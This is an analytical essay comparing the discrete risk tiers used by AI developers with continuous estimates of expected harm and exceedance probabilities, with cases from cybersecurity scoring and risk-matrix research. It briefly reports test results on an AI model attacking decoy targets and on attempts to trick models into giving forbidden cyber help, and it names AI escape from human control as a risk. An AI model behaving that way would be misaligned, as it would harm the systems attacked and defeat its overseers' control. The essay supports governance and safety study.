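# Continuous probabilistic risk estimates as a replacement for discrete AI risk tiers

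## Risk tiers in use today and the proposal to replace them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and some of the governments that regulate them, manage dangerous abilities by placing each model in one of a few ordered categories, called risk tiers. Each tier has safeguards set in advance, and higher tiers require stricter security, narrower access or even a halt to training. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that developers should report, in addition to tiers or in place of them, how much harm they expect a model to cause in a year, or how likely that harm is to exceed a stated amount. People disagree about what these estimates would mean and how far they could be trusted.

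### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk managers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. A hazard is a source of possible harm. For an AI model, it is mainly something the model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser. Harm is the damage that occurs, such as a hospital losing its records, a company paying a ransom or people dying. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes this definition from international technical standards.

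A hazard alone is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because someone has to want to attack, get hold of the model, pick a target and get past its defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, therefore calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the damage if it does. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $2 million of damage with each success. The expected loss without the model, called the baseline risk, is then $20 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to $40 million, and the additional $20 million is the model's uplift. If the targets then improve their defences and push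 the success rate back down, the risk falls even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

A threshold is a value, fixed beforehand, above which extra safeguards are due. Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, regardless of how likely harm is, while risk thresholds are based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give two examples of risk thresholds from other industries, which have used them for decades. United States aviation guidance limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The European Union's AI Act uses a third kind, a compute threshold, and classes general-purpose models as posing systemic risk when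 their training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, because computing power is easy to measure early but is a very rough guide to risk.

### How a tier works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how its tiers work in the most detail. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of capability and only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It classes a capability as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

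| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat with no person involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction |
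| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to each OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for instance by delivering a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on a model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee may decide whether the model has reached either tier, or ask for deeper work such as red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies. It also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

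If the model has crossed a risk threshold, a second report lists the ways the planned release could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, and its rule was to halt further development of such a model until it had.

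OpenAI assigns a model to a category based on its capability, then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It expresses this risk judgement in words, not as a number. Version 2 also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, on the grounds that they had played no operational part in the work.

The cybersecurity threshold was first fully tested in 2026, with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. The company began to monitor all of Astra's work with software tools before it had proved that the model met the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was in the Critical category.

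OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

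OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, with decoy targets planted around an almost impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

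These are the company's own tests, and they measure behaviour under test conditions. Estimating risk from them would require knowing how many people will try to misuse the model, what the remaining 8.5 per cent of requests would let them do, and what damage would follow. *Path to Astra* contains no such estimate. It classifies the model as Critical and the remaining risk as acceptable, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI puts the yearly chance of severe harm nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

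### The schemes in late 2026

OpenAI has said that it will change these rules. In August 2026 it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, and it continued to use the existing categories. When it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, it rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. The documentation would be modelled on the safety case,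 a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear operators already have to make. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

Anthropic has moved further away from discrete tiers. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, moved away from what *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post not written on Anthropic's behalf, calls "hard commitments". The post predicts anger at the change but points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise those commitments. In version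 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and the notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. According to a news summary, *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, the reports come out every three to six months and cover capabilities, threats and safeguards, with outside review in some cases.

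Anthropic still assesses models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 (help with known weapons) and CB-2 (help with novel ones). It revised CB-2 in version 3.3, in May 2026. The news summary that reported this revision also reports that Anthropic acknowledges growing uncertainty about how to measure capability thresholds, especially in biology. This matters for the comparison with estimates because critics of estimates often assume that developers can at least measure capability.

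*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, tabulates the main developers' cyber thresholds. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first cyber level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording combines capability with risk, but it gives no figure for expected harm, so two careful assessors could place the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and identifies the abilities that would make them possible. It calls the results risk thresholds, though they specify no likelihood. The small developer Magic uses numbers, including a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's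 costs, but they measure how much the model helps an attacker, not how often attacks will happen.

### Tiers of capability and tiers of harm

Tiers can also be defined by expected harm instead of capabilities. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines them this way and fixes the safeguards for each tier in advance. In its illustration, an 85 per cent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of the former and a 5 per cent chance of the latter might both be unacceptable. The British nuclear limits similarly divide a continuous scale into unacceptable, intermediate and broadly acceptable regions.

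Capability tiers and estimates of expected harm can group models differently. Suppose a developer offers one copy of a model to fifty vetted security firms and lets anyone download another. Both copies have the same capabilities, so they fall in the same capability tier and can be treated differently only through the safeguards chosen afterwards. Their estimates of expected harm would probably differ widely from the start.

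A continuous measure does not necessarily measure risk. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, proposes shared standards under which all developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set those thresholds largely by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is continuous, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", but it does not measure who will use the model or what they will do with it. Replacing the High and Critical tiers with perplexity would make the measurement finer without improving estimates of how likely a hazard is to lead to harm.

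### The strong and the weak proposal

The strong form of the proposal replaces tiers with published risk estimates. A developer would estimate the risk of a planned release and compare it with a limit set beforehand. If the estimate was too high, the developer would add safeguards and estimate again until it came under the limit. Koessler and colleagues call this using risk thresholds directly, and find that it is the most common way other industries use them. This approach normally keeps the limit but removes the intermediate tiers, which assign the same standard package of safeguards to every model in a tier.

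The weak form keeps the tiers but uses risk estimates to set their thresholds. Someone first sets a tolerable level of risk. Analysts then build a risk model, an explicit account of the steps from hazard to harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That capability becomes the threshold, and day-to-day testing still checks whether a model has reached it. Koessler and colleagues found this indirect use less common in other fields, with United States nuclear regulators as an exception.

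Support for the weak form is much broader than for the strong one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, which would be the main basis for decisions. They want risk estimates to inform the capability thresholds without determining them. Caputo and colleagues, at the Oxford initiative, would use the estimate to define the tiers themselves wherever quantification is possible. Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, provide a method for producing claims of the form "an X per cent probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which a developer or regulator could compare with a limit. Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley, want thresholds to be quantitative and probabilistic so that developers can tell when they are getting close to one, but they offer no definitive threshold. None of the four groups calls for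 abolishing tiers now, though their arguments would lead to the strong form if the estimates were good enough.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the better guide in principle, because they limit harm itself, which is what society cares about, whereas capability thresholds limit a proxy for it. Setting a limit before the results come in also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds. But they stop short of basing decisions directly on risk thresholds, because risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate and a company that needs a low estimate to release a model would be tempted to produce one. They would give risk thresholds an increasingly direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

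## What is lost when a risk is sorted into a tier

Sorting a model into a tier discards information even when the tiers measure harm directly and the underlying estimates are correct. Suppose a regulator draws a line at $1 billion of expected yearly harm, requires strict safeguards above it, and publishes only which side of the line each model falls on. Three models come up for review. The last two columns show where each model stands after its developer adds a safeguard that halves the harm.

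| Model | Expected yearly harm | Tier | Harm with the safeguard | Tier with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | Lower | $5 million | Lower |
| B | $900 million | Lower | $450 million | Lower |
| C | $1.1 billion | Upper | $550 million | Lower |

Models A and B share a label, although the expected harm from B is ninety times as large. A regulator who has only the labels cannot tell which to inspect first. The developers' own capability tiers may group risks that differ even more.

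Models B and C differ by $200 million (about 22 per cent), yet the regulator treats them quite differently. Estimates of harm from AI will rarely be accurate to within 22 per cent, so an analyst's choice of a single input could decide which model gets the strict safeguards. A limit applied to a published estimate can also separate two similar models, but readers can at least see that both are close to the limit.

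Tier labels also can't be added together. Five lower-tier models could mean $50 million of expected harm a year or $4.5 billion. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard on risk assessment that recognises this problem in risk matrices, the grids that many organisations use to rate hazards by likelihood and severity. According to the standard, no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) raises the problem for AI, where several models could each stay below a catastrophic threshold but exceed it together. Dollar estimates can be added, but a simple sum is not always right. If two models give the same help to the same attackers, adding their uplifts counts some of the harm twice, and if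 attackers combine models, the total could be larger than the sum.

Most safety work also leaves a risk's label unchanged. Halving the harm from B would prevent $450 million of damage a year without changing its label, while cutting the harm from C by 10 per cent would prevent only $110 million but move it down a tier. A company that wanted good labels on a limited safety budget would work on C and stop once it fell below the threshold. Publishing the estimates next to the tiers would remove much of this incentive, if someone outside the company paid attention to them.

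### Cox on risk matrices

The mathematical criticism of risk categories is older than the AI frameworks. A risk matrix usually has rows for likelihood and columns for severity, and each cell carries a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. One reason is what Cox calls range compression, where risks of very different size get the same rating, as with models A and B.

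A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox showed this with a two-by-two grid, as Vatanpour and colleagues explain. The grid splits frequency and severity into low and high halves. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, one that is high on both is a high risk, and any other is a medium risk. In Cox's example, more frequent hazards are less severe, and frequency and severity always add up to the same total.

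If the frequency and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75 and a matrix divides both scales at 0.5, every medium hazard poses less risk than every low one. For example, a hazard with frequency 0.375 and severity 0.375 is rated low, but its risk, the product of the two, is about 0.14. A hazard with frequency 0.05 and severity 0.70 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.035. A manager choosing between a low and a medium hazard to address would do better to choose at random than to follow the ratings, which is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated.

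Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on infections from blood transfusions in Canada, using prevalence figures for 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated across the twelve infections, as the criticism requires, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Range compression was severe, with the low category holding risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread. The matrix did not put the real infections in the wrong order, and reversals appeared only after the researchers added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. This is a single small test, and the severity scores were judgements, so it shows that Cox's reversal can happen in realistic conditions but not how often it does.

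Cox also set out conditions that a sensible matrix should meet, which eight2late's blog post *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises. One is that a small change in likelihood or impact should not move a risk straight from the lowest category to the highest. A scheme with only one dividing line, like the imaginary regulator's, cannot meet that condition, and the usual remedy is to add a middle tier.

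Capability tiers are not risk matrices, because they leave out likelihood. But something like Cox's negative correlation can still arise, since developers tend to give their most capable models to fewer people, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. A High model open to the public might well cause more expected harm than GPT-6 Cyber, which is rated Critical, and the labels would not show it. OpenAI could fairly answer that it restricted the release because of the Critical rating. In that case the rating is useful for choosing safeguards but misleading as a ranking of the remaining risk.

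People who use risk matrices often try to restore the detail lost in sorting. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a United States Army matrix that gives each cell a score as well as a colour, with scores in the red cells ranging from 3.8 to 4.4. Wall found no explanation of how the Army chose the numbers behind these scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 faults of this kind, including the neglect of uncertainty, and recommends fully quantitative methods instead.

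### Severity scores and exploit probabilities

The best available test of a switch from categories to probabilities comes from software security. Organisations learn of far more flaws in their software than they can fix, so they must choose which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 and sorts the scores into bands, with High starting at 7. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that instead estimates, each day, the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS has no category labels and does not estimate the impact of an attack.

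Early results favoured the probabilities. According to *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), a company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more would have fixed 813 flaws and caught 25 per cent of the exploited ones. The first EPSS model would have caught as many with 181 fixes. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) tested the third version on about 192,000 published flaws. It took the forecasts as of 1 December 2022 and counted the flaws that attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days.

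| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws fixed | Share of exploited flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS probability of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | about 82% |

For the same protection, a company using EPSS would fix just under 14,000 flaws, while one using CVSS would fix about 110,000. EPSS's probabilities also matched what happened. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for a forecast that gave every flaw the average rate of about 4 per cent.

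These figures are impressive, but they do not show that probabilities are inherently better than categories. EPSS's developers ran the test themselves. EPSS also uses 1,477 inputs, including components of the CVSS score, and accounts for events after a flaw becomes public, such as the release of attack code. The CVSS base score cannot reflect later events and is meant to describe severity, not predict attacks. Most of the gain may therefore come from EPSS having better information and being designed to predict attacks.

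A later test by outsiders helps separate the two effects. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used EPSS and CVSS scores from 30 days after publication to select 5 per cent of newly published flaws for analysis under each system. They checked which flaws the United States cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws over the following 180 days. Of the 40 added flaws that were published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS caught 16 and CVSS caught 5.

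Part of the trouble with CVSS was its coarse scale, which allows at most 101 values. Of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, and the researchers had to choose among the tied flaws by date of publication. The best possible choice would have given CVSS 9 catches. The coarse scale therefore accounts for at most four of the eleven catches by which CVSS fell behind.

The flaw CVE-2025-68613 shows how fresher information helps. A week after publication it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 0.035, and both systems selected it. By day 30 its EPSS probability had risen to 0.638, but it had dropped off the CVSS list because a different assessor's CVSS score of 8.8 had taken precedence. CISA added it to the catalogue in March 2026.

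The result was less clear for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026. CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5 if ties had been broken differently. Eleven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. In each period, both systems missed more than half of the flaws that were later listed. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested the fourth version of EPSS, and a fifth version has been in use since June 2026.

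The lesson for AI is limited mainly by a lack of outcome data. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation, covering more than 12,000 flaws over six and a half years, and could check a forecast after a month. Severe AI harms have so far been too rare to provide comparable data. EPSS also estimates only the likelihood of an attack, so even a perfect AI equivalent would provide just one of the factors in expected harm.

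### How far developers' frameworks use numbers

The developers' published frameworks contain very few of the numbers needed to estimate harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

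Scores were especially low on risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company says it will accept. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others were below 10. None of the twelve companies expresses its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. xAI names a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but, like OpenAI, does not state what probability of it would be acceptable. No company sets a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

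The ratings reflect the views of SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling. Malcolm Murray worked on both its method and these scores. The group assessed what companies had written down, not what they do, and it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. It also calls its criteria aspirational. But readers who reject the scoring can still confirm from the documents that they state no probabilities.

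In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none provided for assigning probabilities to anything. They want developers to estimate the total risk from their work before and after safeguards, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits.

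Collman and colleagues' best example is highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic had left out of its commitments because the ability was not yet well enough understood. They accept that a company may set a danger aside if it can support a claim that the risk is below some stated percentage. They don't accept poor understanding as a reason, because a poorly understood danger may be a large one. A tier scheme leaves out any danger that has no threshold, whereas an estimate of total risk would have to include it as a number with a wide margin of uncertainty.

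The authors also answer the objection that people would dispute the developers' numbers. They write that this is partly the purpose, since outsiders can criticise a stated number but can do little with an unstated belief. This seems right but incomplete. The authors expect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, and they argue that competition gives companies strong reasons not to produce one. A company under that pressure could also publish a number that is too low, and the authors rely on outside criticism to expose it.

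Kasirzadeh treats the frameworks as a measurement problem. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, in the 2023 policy that Kasirzadeh examined, served as a ranked proxy for it, based on test results and other signs. Such a measure must be valid, meaning that the levels track the real risk, and reliable, meaning that different assessors would assign the same level. Kasirzadeh doubts that the levels meet either requirement. Testers may miss what a determined attacker would find, and a model placed a level too low would be released with safeguards that are too weak.

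Kasirzadeh's criticism is not an argument for replacing levels with numbers. Anthropic's policy used figures to define a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, and Kasirzadeh objects that it gave no rigorous reason for them. A company could argue for a higher figure to escape stricter rules. The proposed remedies include more conservative levels with a wider safety margin, which would keep the tiers but move their thresholds. It is also fair to test an estimate in dollars for validity and reliability, and a precise-looking figure could fail both tests.

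### Tiers as commitments

A tier is both a measurement and a commitment by the developer to take certain steps if a model reaches it. Most of these criticisms address only the measurement. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal form of a tier as a pair of thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards. When a model's test results pass the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet theirs, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. A developer that publishes an estimate of $900 million has not committed to any action until someone attaches a rule to the estimate.

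Software security has a similar scheme, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which uses the likelihood of exploitation, the severity, current attacks and the system's exposure to reach a decision instead of a score. The factors depend on who is deciding, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), so a vendor writing a patch considers different ones from a company installing it.

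Tiers can also be easy to check. If a threshold is a test score and the safeguard is a specific control, an outsider only needs to confirm the score and that the control is in place. Checking an estimate of yearly harm means examining every assumption in the risk model behind it. The advantage of tiers depends on clear wording, but Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks define their thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. According to the international standard on risk assessment, matrices are also quick and easy to use, but different raters often reach different results.

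A tier also lets a developer act before anyone has agreed on an estimate. OpenAI began monitoring Astra more closely weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Analysts could easily have spent those weeks arguing over expected harm.

Wall disputes the general form of this defence, that matrices are the only option when data are scarce. Wall argues that the experts who place hazards in cells would do more good by helping to build a quantitative model, and sketches one for earthquake damage. But that model relies on geologists for the frequency and size of earthquakes, and on engineers and insurers for the damage. Nobody has comparable records for attacks with AI-designed pathogens, so the defence is stronger for AI than for earthquakes.

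The value of the commitments depends on how firmly developers make them. No framework scored above 50 per cent in SaferAI's ratings for having a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. OpenAI's framework and the Anthropic policy that SaferAI assessed both let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. California's SB 53 gives the commitments some legal force, since a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, but a court would probably find it easier to decide whether a promised safeguard was in place than whether an estimate of harm was reasonable.

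## Which number to report: expected harm or the probability of crossing a threshold

A developer that publishes a risk estimate has to choose which quantity to report. It can report expected harm, which is the probability-weighted average of the harm over a period such as a year, or the probability that the harm will exceed a stated amount. Two models with the same expected harm can differ a thousandfold on that probability, so the choice can determine which looks more dangerous.

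### Two meanings of crossing a threshold

"The probability of crossing a threshold" can mean either the probability that a model has a certain capability or the probability that harm in a given period will exceed a stated amount, which is called the exceedance probability. OpenAI made a rough claim of the first kind when it said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI has called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

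Suppose testers are 90 per cent sure that a model can run a cyberattack unaided. If it can, analysts put the yearly chance of more than $1 billion in damage at 0.5 per cent, and if it can't, at 0.1 per cent. The exceedance probability, meaning the overall chance of damage above $1 billion that year, is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.46 per cent. A press release could correctly give the chance of crossing "the threshold" as 90 per cent, if it meant the capability, or as 0.46 per cent, if it meant the damage. If further testing made the testers certain that the model had this capability, the exceedance probability would rise only to 0.5 per cent.

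Most published estimates concern capability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper led by SaferAI, that a capability score is an input to a risk model rather than its output, because it is not expressed in the units of harm and likelihood that decision-makers need.

### Expected harm and the exceedance curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst lists the scenarios and gives each one a probability p and a harm x. Both candidate numbers come from this list:

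- Expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ
- Exceedance probability at an amount x = the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios whose harm is greater than x

Adding the probabilities works only if no two scenarios can happen in the same period. Otherwise the analyst has to work out the total harm for each possible combination.

An exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, plots the exceedance probability for every amount of harm. The area under the curve equals the expected harm, but the expected harm alone is not enough to reconstruct the curve. When the harm is a number of deaths, engineers call the curve an FN curve. According to TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk*, the nuclear industry introduced FN curves in the 1960s, and many industries now use them to display and limit risks.

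The following table compares a 10 per cent chance each year of a $1 billion loss (risk A) with a 0.01 per cent chance each year of a $1 trillion loss (risk B).

| Quantity | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of losing more than $100 million | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of losing more than $10 billion | 0 | 0.01% |
| Chance of losing more than $500 billion | 0 | 0.01% |

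A $1 billion loss about once every ten years and a $1 trillion loss about once every 10,000 years have the same expected annual loss, but the probability of exceeding a given amount differs between them for every amount below $1 trillion. Insurers could cover the $1 billion loss, while the $1 trillion loss might set off a financial crisis. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it treats cases like these as the same.

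The probability of exceeding a single amount doesn't show how far losses could go beyond it. Risk B has the same chance of exceeding $10 billion as a risk with a 0.01 per cent chance of a $100 trillion loss. The result also depends heavily on the amount chosen. In the earlier example of criminals who attempt 200 attacks a year, the new model doubled the expected loss from $20 million to $40 million. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing more than $30 million in a year rises from about 4 per cent to about 86 per cent, while the chance of losing more than $100 million is practically zero with or without the model. A developer that picked the amount after seeing the results could make the same model look very dangerous or harmless.

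Unlike expected harm, the probability of crossing a threshold can't be added across models. If ten models are each certain to cause $200 million of damage, each has no chance of crossing a $1 billion threshold, but their combined damage is certain to cross it.

The main weakness of expected harm is that rare disasters can dominate it, and analysts know least about how likely those are. A model that posed both risk A and risk B would have an expected loss of $200 million, half of it from an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If analysts had underestimated that chance tenfold, the correct expected loss would be $1.1 billion, but the chance of losing more than $500 million would rise only from 10.01 to 10.1 per cent.

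A 1981 report for the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, was limited by the same lack of evidence. It compared deaths from natural and man-made hazards, using both expected values and curves for most of them. For nuclear, coal, oil and gas power, which had not caused a catastrophe, it used only estimated expected values. AI has no record of catastrophes either, so the far end of any AI curve would have to come from a model of how such harm might happen.

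A developer can report more than one number. Publishing the whole exceedance curve would probably be most useful, or else expected harm with the probabilities of exceeding two or three amounts of harm that someone outside the company has fixed beforehand. Other industries offer some precedent, since Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who set limits on deaths use several pairs of likelihood and severity more often than a single pair.

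### Choices that change the number

Two analysts can publish very different numbers for the same model because they have measured different things. The most troublesome choice is whether to report the total risk or the uplift, meaning the increase due to AI. Koessler and colleagues prefer uplift where AI worsens an existing risk, but they want it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a new risk, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so total risk and uplift are the same.

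Uplift at a loss threshold can mean either the increase in the probability that total losses exceed the threshold or the probability that the losses added by the model exceed it. In the example of the 200 attacks, the model raises the chance of losing more than $30 million by over 80 percentage points. But the chance that the model adds more than $30 million of losses is only about 4 per cent, assuming that every attack that would have succeeded without it still succeeds. A developer that reports "the uplift at $30 million" needs to specify which of these it has calculated.

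The right baseline is also unclear. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include AI systems already in use and, if so, whether that includes the company's own. Suppose two developers release equally capable models at about the same time. Either model alone would raise the criminals' success rate to 10 per cent, and both together would raise it no further. If each developer includes the other's model in its baseline, each reports no uplift, though the two releases have added $20 million a year in damage. If neither does, each reports $20 million and the total appears to be $40 million. Koessler and colleagues also worry that if the baseline includes competitors' expected future models, each company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless. An estimate for the whole industry would avoid this problem, but no single developer has the information to make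 one.

The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI companies, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year estimate would leave out that risk. A 1 per cent yearly chance adds up to nearly 10 per cent over ten years if it stays constant. Risks per deployment also add up. A company that releases six models a year, each with a separate 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, has a yearly risk of about 3 per cent.

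The number also depends on which harms count. Koessler and colleagues report that United States aerospace regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly the sum. For AI, someone also has to decide whether to include indirect harms, such as the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI systems. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so the estimate may have to cover harm anywhere, whereas nuclear regulators look mainly at people living near the plant.

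Analysts can convert deaths into dollars, but they need a value for a human life, which people will dispute. They can also keep deaths and dollars separate. Kaplan and Garrick replace the curve with a surface, which gives the probability that two kinds of damage will both exceed given amounts. Their example is a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, which gives the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose of radiation. A similar table for an AI model could cover both deaths and financial losses, though few readers would find it easy to use.

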